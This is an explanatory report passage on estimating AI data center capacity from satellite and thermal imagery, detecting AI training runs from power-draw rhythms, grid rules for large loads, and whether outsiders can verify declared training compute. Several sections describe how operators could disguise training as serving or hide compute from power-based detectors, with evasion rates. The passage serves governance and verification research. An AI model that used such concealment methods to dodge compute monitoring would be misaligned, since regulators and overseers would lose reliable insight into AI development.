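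Satellites also can't track how hard steelworks with electric arc furnaces are running. TransitionZero limits its heat method to sites with blast furnaces, which made 71% of the world's steel in 2023. As steelmakers switch to electricity to cut emissions, satellites will be able to track a smaller share of the industry.

These gaps matter when someone uses the estimates to accuse a company of under-reporting. Lancellotti and colleagues cite an analysis in which Climate TRACE's figures were more than three times what several companies had disclosed. A difference that large would be good reason to investigate a plant whose plume had been measured, but if a gas plant had been assigned the national average, the estimate could easily be the figure that is wrong.

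## Estimating the capacity of AI data centers from satellite images, 2024 to 2026

Power stations often have a public capacity figure, so analysts can concentrate on the load factor. Companies that run AI data centers rarely publish full figures for capacity or load factor, so outsiders must first estimate how much computing equipment a site can power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has made the most detailed public attempt. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched a database of 13 large American sites. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

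### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually reads about a site before looking for it in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as sources of leads. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

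Three kinds of equipment together distinguish a data center from a warehouse, which looks much the same from above. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, standing on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows along the building. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often indoors. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. Free Sentinel-2 images, with 10-metre pixels, are detailed enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built.

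Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the site can use. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas follow:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

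total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW a tower. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

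144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The match supports estimating cooling capacity from fans, but the permit provides no check on the later steps. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power could be from 175 to 210 MW.

To get from power to chips, Epoch uses:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

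The overheads cover the other equipment that each AI chip needs, such as memory and networking. For servers not built around Nvidia chips, Epoch uses a combined factor of 1.74. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. It can run about 57,500 of them. If each chip peaks at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site has about 116,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵. (That is twice the speed in the European Commission's example, because Epoch counts operations on less precise, 8-bit numbers.)

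Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. If nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from who owns the site and which chips that company was acquiring about three months before the site opened. This guess can affect the capacity estimate more than the fan count does. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. For 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge capacity by a factor of two or more, even with a perfect figure for power.

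### Errors and coverage

Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 200 MW, that is a range of 143 to 280 MW. The factor applies only to power, so the error in H100-equivalents is larger wherever Epoch has to guess which chips a site uses.

The error figure is based on limited evidence. Epoch has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had a reference value, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate at an unfamiliar site. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the prediction, depending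 on how the operator runs it.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, but the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The researchers had reason to doubt the estimate because it was implausibly high for a building that size, but they might not have noticed a similar mistake that inflated an estimate by 50%.

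Epoch reduces such errors by comparing sources. It had six estimates of the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity. Using such reports is reasonable for a public database, but a regulator testing a company's claim would have to leave out any estimate that came from the company.

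The method also doesn't work on every building. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, up from about 15% when the database launched a year earlier. Most of the sites are American, and Epoch acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing power. Most leads come from news and public records, so the 46% is also weak evidence of how likely Epoch is to find a large site that its owner wanted to hide.

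### Announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements with images of two sites. Its author had annotated images for Epoch, so the study is not a fully independent test of Epoch's method.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman that would open by the third quarter of 2025. It said work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. Its April statement also gave a new completion date for the first phase, December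 2026, which fits the images much better than the original schedule did.

The second site is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its chatbot Grok. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation there. From that figure, the author estimated 150 MW for a newer substation that looked about the same size, which matched the utility's later announcement. Epoch's model, which uses the cooling equipment, gave roughly 200 to 500 MW for the whole site. That range includes the published 300 MW but is too wide to confirm it more than roughly.

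According to the Federation, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread because analysts can't easily use them to determine the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The Omaha and Ajman cases support this, but Heim and Pilz seem to have been right about the chips. Epoch still gets the chip type from purchasing data or company statements, and its power figures show how much a site could draw, not how much it uses. The Federation suggests that images taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, which would help analysts estimate the number of chips but not identify their type.

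Satellite images are most useful for checking whether a building will be ready on time. In 2026 the satellite-analysis company SynMax compared images of American data center projects with permit filings. Nearly 40% of the projects due for completion that year were more than three months behind, according to Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. Some sites linked to Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI had too little cleared ground and foundation work to meet their dates. The images don't show the cause of the delays, which industry executives attributed to a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. A missed schedule is also a failed forecast, and doesn't show that a company made a false statement about what it had already built.

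### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may not have its chips yet, so Epoch looks for signs of activity. One sign is a colored smear over the cooling fans, which appears because many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, and a spinning blade moves slightly between them. Another sign is condensed water vapor above the cooling towers, though, as at power stations, its absence on a warm, dry day is only weak evidence that the site is inactive.

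Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses both signs to follow a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese government publishes little of the permit data available in the United States:

| Date | What Epoch reported | Estimated IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; no vapor and a crane at Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
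| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The last row was still Epoch's estimate for the site in November 2026. If its usual error applies, the true IT power is probably between about 120 and 240 MW. The number of chips is less certain because Epoch also relies on a reported figure that about 76% of rack space in the wider Horinger area is in use. At that rate, a building with room for 100,000 chips would hold 76,000. If the real share were 50%, it would hold about a third fewer, but the fans would look the same in satellite images. Any error in the reported figure therefore carries over into Epoch's chip estimate, much as an atmospheric inversion can contain errors from the inventory it starts from.

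Turning fans show that an operator is removing heat, but not how much. The Federation notes that an image can't establish fan speed. Epoch's figures for a running building are therefore closer to an upper limit on use than to a measurement of it.

Estimates of the number of working chips sometimes rely on evidence from outside the satellite image. In an entry quoted by 404 Media, Epoch judged 110,000 Nvidia chips to be operational because the site's gas turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Musk had posted about the site earlier. The turbines were good evidence that the site had power, but the figure of 110,000 is very unlikely to have come from looking at them.

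Thermal satellites might do better. SatVu, the British company whose images showed blast furnaces shutting down at Dunkirk, launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. The Federation expects useful features of data centers to be visible at that resolution but leaves the question to future research. A thermal image gives only temperature, so an analyst also needs the airflow to calculate the heat leaving a chiller, just as the analysts at Yongbyon needed the flow of cooling water. The heat from cooling towers is even harder to estimate, because they shed most of it by evaporating water, which warms the air relatively little.

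A company that sells thermal estimates of data center activity should have to pass a blind test like those for methane satellites. Several data centers could record their power use hourly while the company estimated it from orbit, and a third party could compare the estimates with the records. The test would have to include sites running at half load, since telling a busy site from an empty one is much easier than telling 50% load from 90%.

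### The gas turbines in Memphis

Thermal images have already contradicted an official statement about an AI data center, xAI's Colossus, although they showed the gas turbines that powered it and not the computers. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups opposed to the turbines, dates the events in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. xAI began installing turbines soon after the project was announced in June 2024. Residents noticed them, and in August the county health department told SELC that it had no permits on file for the site. (The Federation's study says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that reply.) In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

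Aerial photographs that SELC published on 9 April 2025 showed 35 turbines. Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. SELC sent up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera, according to *Inside the reporting* by the news organisation Floodlight (not the emissions analyst of the same name that works with SatVu). The thermal images, released on 24 April, showed 33 turbines giving off heat, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog.

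The mayor's figure was far more likely wrong than right. The images cover one moment, and a turbine stays hot for a while after it stops, but at least 18 of the 33 turbines would have to have been cooling down when the aircraft passed for his figure to be correct. He may have repeated what xAI told him, and the images can't show whether anyone meant to mislead. They also don't show how much power each turbine was producing.

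The test was also unusually easy, because a running turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings, each turbine stands separately in the open, and anyone could compare the claimed number with a count. None of these conditions applies to chips inside a building.

The images didn't settle whether xAI had broken the law. Willison quotes a webinar speaker who defended xAI. The speaker accepted that 35 turbines were on site but argued that temporary turbines needed no permit for up to 364 days. The county took a similar position. In January 2026, the EPA said that even portable or temporary turbines need permits.

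On 17 June 2025 SELC gave xAI notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. By then, satellite images had shown xAI removing some smaller turbines and installing three larger ones. SELC says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after this notice. But thermal images from 1 July still showed 24 turbines on site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The county approved 15 the next day. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says the removal came only after that approval. The July images fit the committee's account better, at least for the nine turbines above the approved 15. By October, the Federation counted 12, within the permitted number. In December, a local board dismissed SELC's appeals as moot.

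### The effect on the air

Measurements of the air were much less conclusive than the count of turbines. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis before and after June 2024. The average rose by 3%, and peak levels immediately around the site rose by 79%. A before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the turbines' effect from changes in weather, traffic or other industry, which could easily account for the 3% rise. Peak levels also depend on a few unusual days.

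In March 2025, before SELC published its count of 35 turbines, University of Memphis researchers released a study that modelled the turbines' effect on air quality and found little. Fine particle pollution would rise by about 1% and nitrogen dioxide would stay well below national limits, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. The study used emissions reported by xAI, so its result held only if those figures were accurate, as The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* pointed out. The researchers say later air measurements confirmed their findings.

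The two studies don't really conflict, because a small average rise in nitrogen dioxide can leave the air within national limits. But a regulator could not have determined from either study whether 15 or 33 turbines were running.

### Southaven and the lawsuit

xAI repeated the approach a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supply a second data center, Colossus 2, just across the state line. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers would be exempt from permits if each stayed less than 12 months. Neighbours began complaining about noise that November. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* published thermal footage from a drone showing unpermitted turbines in operation. In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 turbines.

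For Colossus 2, the most revealing numbers came from official records. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW. In July, emails between regulators revealed 59 unpermitted turbines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reports that state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines by that month and that the plant's capacity in July was about 1,775 MW. xAI probably added some of the turbines after April. Even so, an estimate of how much power Colossus 2 could draw based on the lawsuit's 495 MW would soon have been too low by a factor of more than three.

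The Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. On 19 October 2026 the court refused the department's request to end the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request on 30 October. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's earlier advice did not bind the court. The ruling lets the NAACP pursue pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

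## AI training loads seen from the power grid

Satellite images can show how much power a data center is built to draw, but not how heavily it is being used, which can be inferred from the electricity it draws. A large training run also makes the site's power draw rise and fall regularly, and a fast enough meter can record this pattern.

### Thousands of chips in step

In most large training runs, each chip calculates with its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before any of them can begin the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chip runs near its maximum power while it calculates and can fall almost to idle during the exchange. Power also drops when the chips pause together while the software saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint), or when a fault stops the job.

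Suppose 50,000 chips each vary their power draw by 500 watts. If they swing together, the site's power moves by 25 MW. If each swings at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical total is about 0.1 MW (500 × √50,000 watts). Ordinary cloud data centers run huge numbers of small, unrelated jobs, so their load changes over minutes or hours, according to *EasyRider* (2026).

Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, recorded the power draw of H100 racks during a large training job. Most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). They write that a single data center's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

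Estimates of how far the power falls differ a lot. *EasyRider* puts the drop at 80–95% of a large cluster's load, within a fraction of a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses a model, built from published measurements, with a drop of about 30%. Part of the difference may come from software that overlaps the exchange with calculation, which leaves chips idle for less time. The readings from Microsoft's racks show a dip in power during the exchange. They are better evidence than *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which describes the exchange as a brief spike.

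Grid engineers worry about how fast a training load pulses as much as about its size. Long transmission lines between regions tend to oscillate below 1 Hz and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 Hz upwards, so a load that pulses at one of these frequencies can build up a damaging vibration. Oscillations also travel long distances. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that in 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz, which still measured 50 MW in New England.

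### Telling training from serving

A site that serves a finished model uses power in response to users' requests, so its load should rise and fall with the working day. A company with customers worldwide would have a flatter daily cycle, and it could flatten the cycle further by running other jobs in quiet hours. The load should have no steady rhythm from second to second, because the software keeps adding and removing requests.

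The most accurate measurements come from inside the server. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy when tested on language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power while the chip updated the model's parameters.

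The two researchers then tried to disguise training as serving. The best disguise scattered small updates among real serving work, and their detector caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that searches for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%. An operator might invent other disguises, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything different.

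A probe like this requires access to the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked what a meter on the whole facility's supply could detect. A real run's rhythm drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip. Temperature alone shifted training speed by 1–2% over a day, according to figures they cite from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Their method therefore follows the rhythm as it moves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and calculates how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

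score = (total contrast along the path − frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

If a path has a contrast of 2 in every frame and moves ten steps, it scores (72 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7. The threshold for declaring training was about 0.91, and one example of serving scored 0.73.

The method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. To avoid that, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% a day.

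An operator could hide a training run by varying how much work the chips do before each exchange. The most effective version of this method avoided detection in 73% of monitoring windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small training experiment, that version needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

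These accuracy figures all come from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation follows Ko and Zhu's model, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the serving part and have not checked it against real measurements. Their method detects a repeating pattern in power use rather than training itself, and bulk serving jobs can produce a similar pattern. A Texas reliability official has also compared the load of AI data centers to that of steel mills, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

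### Who can see the rhythm

Many meters report an average over some period, which can erase the swings. For a swing with frequency f and a meter that averages over τ seconds:

share of the swing that survives = |sin(πfτ)| ÷ (πfτ)

For a 30 MW swing about once a second, this gives:

| Averaging time | Share that survives | Swing in the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | 29.5 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 19 MW |
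| 1 second | about zero | about zero |
| 5 minutes | at most 0.1% | at most 0.03 MW |
| 15 minutes | at most 0.04% | at most 0.01 MW |

The operator has the best access to power readings, but its routine records may be too coarse to show the rhythm. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each rack's power supply takes a reading every tenth of a second and averages the readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. Kimpson's method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A regulator using Meta's ordinary rack logs would therefore probably find no clear rhythm, even if nobody had altered them.

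Utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. An analyst can use these records to calculate a site's load factor and often to see when a large job starts or stops, but not to see individual training steps. Grid operators also receive faster readings through their control systems. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes* proposes searching these faster readings for a job spread over several sites, since power use at all of them would rise and fall together.

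Grid operators have already noticed oscillations. Slides from the CIGRE US National Committee (2025), a group of power engineers, list one event involving a computing load in Texas and another involving a data center in the area of Dominion, a Virginia utility. Tracing an oscillation to its source is harder. In NERC's *LLTF Kickoff Presentations*, one of the listed risks is that data centers set off an oscillation that nobody can trace in time to stop it. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the grid's reliability standards.)

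An outsider with a sensor plugged into a wall socket could learn much less. The Florida oscillation suggests that a frequency sensor could detect a very large, slow swing from far away, but one sensor would not show where it came from. Voltage gives more local information because it differs from street to street.

Whisker Labs, an American company, collected the largest set of home voltage readings, using about 770,000 sensors to look for harmonics, which are distortions at multiples of the grid's normal 60 Hz. The readings have led to a dispute, though not about training. More than half of the homes with the worst readings were within 20 miles of major data centers, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*. This alone is weak evidence that data centers cause the distortions, since data centers are often built near cities, where there are many homes with good and bad readings alike.

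Local comparisons are more persuasive. CleanTechnica reports that in Prince William County, Virginia, about 6% of 1,100 sensors showed distortion above 8%, nearly all of them within 7 miles of significant data center activity. In York County, more than 80 miles from the nearest major activity, the average was below 3%. Dominion says it has not observed the levels that Whisker Labs reports. ComEd, a utility in Illinois, said Whisker Labs' measures were neither industry-standard nor substantiated, according to Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste*. Independent engineers could settle much of this dispute by putting calibrated instruments in a sample of the same homes. Many kinds of electronic equipment produce harmonics, and even if Whisker Labs is right, harmonics wouldn't show whether a data center was training a model or serving one.

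### NERC's rules for large loads

Grid rules may produce better records than any outsider's sensor. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, after finding that grid companies generally lacked procedures for handling computing loads. NERC asks planners to find out how fast each site's power use can change and whether the site will do AI training, serving, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. A switch from data storage to AI training should count as a change to the site, which triggers new studies. NERC also asks transmission owners to install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during a disturbance.

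The alert has two weaknesses as evidence about training. Grid companies had to report by August what they had done, but NERC can't penalise them for ignoring the advice. And the site's operator supplies the description of what the site does. A NERC working group said in E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* that some data centers don't share enough information even about when they switch to backup power.

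In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for computing loads (Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft that passed its final industry ballot in October covers sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 50 MW of IT power could run nearly 29,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each, so fairly large clusters could fall below the threshold.

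Sudden disconnections have made the rules more urgent. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that on 22 July data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance. The computers may have kept working, so a sudden fall in grid power doesn't prove that a training run stopped. In November PJM asked FERC to approve rules that would keep large computing sites connected during disturbances. PJM has not yet written limits on how quickly the sites' power use may change.

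### How operators smooth the load

Limits on power swings would protect the grid but also remove much of the evidence of training. According to Choukse and colleagues, a utility may restrict how fast a site's power rises or falls, how much it changes over short periods, and how much it varies at certain frequencies, such as 0.1–20 Hz. The periodic power swings that Kimpson's method is designed to detect fall entirely within that band.

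Software can already fill the dips in a training site's power use. At Meta's 150 MW site, a program runs meaningless calculations whenever a chip would otherwise be idle, using up to 800 watts per chip. Ardestani and colleagues found that it slowed the real work by less than 3% and completely removed the training pulses from the site's power. Meta's engineers were trying to protect the grid rather than evade a detector, so a faint rhythm may remain. In Kimpson's simulations, filling the dips was one of eight ways to hide training, and the detection method still caught every run that used it. Somebody needs to test the method on a real smoothed site like Meta's before relying on that result.

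Nvidia has built smoothing into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns extra electricity to stay above it. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Short peaks can still reach 110%, so power can swing by about 20% of the rating, and a 100 MW job could not meet a 10 MW limit on swings this way. The feature also wears out. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts its life at one to two years, depending on use, which is why Oracle prefers software. Choukse and colleagues expect it to last for a reasonable share of a chip's usual five-year life.

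Batteries or capacitors can flatten the load without wasting much energy. They charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while the chips calculate. Suppose a site alternates between 100 MW and 50 MW every half second. To hold the grid supply at 75 MW, the batteries or capacitors have to provide 25 MW for half a second, which is only 3.5 kilowatt-hours. The expensive part is equipment that can handle 25 MW and survive a charge and discharge every second. A meter between the storage and the chips would still record the power swings, but the operator would have to let someone install it.

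Slower changes are much harder to hide with storage. If the same site's load fell from 100 MW to 20 MW for a ten-minute repair, a battery would have to absorb 13 megawatt-hours, nearly 4,000 times as much, to keep the grid supply steady. Running meaningless calculations during the repair would also hide the drop, but would waste the same 13 megawatt-hours. The utility will therefore probably still see starts, long stops and total monthly energy use after the second-by-second rhythm has been smoothed out. These show how busy a site was, but a steady load of 100 MW could come from a smoothed training run or from bulk serving.

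On-site generation can hide even a site's total power use from the utility. A site that makes all its own power may have no grid meter, and one that makes half will appear to use only half as much as it does. Swings in training load strain simple gas turbines, so such sites often need batteries as well, according to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026). The turbines still burn fuel, which a gas supplier can meter, and give off hot exhaust like the plumes a thermal camera recorded in Memphis.

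## Could outside observation test a training compute claim?

Satellite analysts and utilities can quantify a data center's power, but developers state training compute as a number of arithmetic operations. Testing a developer's claim therefore requires converting power into operations, and each step of the conversion adds error.

### From megawatts to operations

Take a site with 100 MW of IT power. Suppose each chip draws 1,200 watts, and multiply by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 to cover memory, networking and other equipment. That makes 2,088 watts a chip:

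100,000,000 ÷ 2,088 ≈ 48,000 chips

If each chip peaks at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training run achieves 35% of that, the site performs about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, it reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 33 hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in two weeks.

The chip's power and speed are assumptions, but figures from real sites suggest they are reasonable. Meta's 150 MW data center has about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or 1,800 watts per chip, including overheads. At that rate, the example site would hold 55,000 chips instead of 48,000. The assumed speed works out to about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, between Epoch's figures for Google's Omaha site now and in 2028.

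Training time also depends on numerical precision. Epoch counts 8-bit operations because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use them. If the chips run at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, a 16-bit run at the same utilization would take four weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Hardware utilization is harder to estimate from outside. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that training runs commonly achieve around 50%, but that utilization ranges from below 1% to about 90% across all kinds of work. The table shows how errors in each step change the time the example site needs to reach 10²⁶. The IT power range is Epoch's usual error, and the other two ranges are rough assumptions.

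| Source of error | Value used | Plausible range | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 71–140 MW | 10–19 |
| Operations per watt (depends on the chip) | as above | half to double | 7–28 |
| Hardware utilization | 35% | 25–50% | 10–19 |
| All three, if the errors are independent | – | factor of 2.3 either way | 6–32 |
| All three wrong in the same direction | – | factor of about 4 either way | 3–54 |

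Because the steps multiply, their errors combine through logarithms, giving a total error of about a factor of 2.3 (√(ln² 1.4 + ln² 2 + ln² 1.4) ≈ 0.84, and e^0.84 ≈ 2.3). The European Commission expects developers to get within 30% of the true figure, but an outsider who can only get within a factor of 2.3 could not dispute a reported figure that was wrong by half.

Even that range assumes that every chip worked on the same training run the whole time, which an outsider usually cannot know.

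### A ceiling but no floor

A site's capacity limits how much training could have happened there. An analyst can calculate a safe upper limit by choosing generous values for every input. With 140 MW, chips twice as efficient as assumed and 90% utilization, the example site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 30 days, seven times the central estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁶. If a company claimed to have trained a model there with 5 × 10²⁷ operations in a month, the claim would almost certainly be false.

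A claim is easier to refute if the building had no roof on the claimed training dates, because it then had no computing capacity. For example, nobody could have trained a model during summer 2025 in the unfinished Ajman building that the Federation of American Scientists studied.

Regulated developers have little reason to exaggerate, however. Investors and the press may reward a company for claiming a huge training run, but reporting one also brings extra legal duties. Regulators have most reason to fear a false claim that a run stayed below the threshold. Knowing a site's capacity can't refute that claim, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, run experiments or fill a tenant's orders. The building and cooling fans at the example site would look the same whether the owner used the chips for two weeks to answer customers' questions or to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

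The example site could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ would take up less than 4% of that, and a run of 10²⁵ about 0.4%. Even an observer who knew the site's yearly total to within 10% could easily miss both.

The ceiling can help rule out large training runs at small sites. Under the same generous assumptions, a site with 1 MW of IT power could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, so a regulator could safely accept that no run of 10²⁶ operations took place entirely there in that time.

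Electricity records give a tighter upper bound on a site's computation because they show how much power it drew rather than how much it could draw. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) thought that a reasonably accurate measurement of a data center's energy use could give a reasonable estimate of the operations performed, though perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. But a year later, Baker and colleagues wrote that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from such measurements.

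Recent experiments support doubts that outside observation could test a compute claim. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy one model of Nvidia chip uses per operation and found that it varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. The same amount of electricity could therefore support very different amounts of computation. Even when an inspector could confirm the format of the declared work, a dishonest operator could have hidden computation equal to at least two-fifths of the chip's capacity, and the team could not rule out hidden computation equal to its full capacity.

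Extra checks and assumptions reduced that share to about 6%. The inspector would have to rerun the declared work on similar hardware and know the chips' clock speed, which no deployable method can yet determine from outside. Kimpson and colleagues did not extend the result to a whole site. If it held for the example site, 6% of capacity would still allow more than 2 × 10²⁶ hidden operations a year.

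### How compute differs from a gas

Most of the conditions that helped outsiders expose false emissions reports are absent for compute. Computation releases nothing that lingers in the air as CFC-11 does, and training a model gives off the same kind of heat as running it for customers.

Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that even training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse are not easily told apart by observation, because both need the same hardware. Generating synthetic training data, which counts towards the European threshold, should also produce power meter readings much like those from serving customers.

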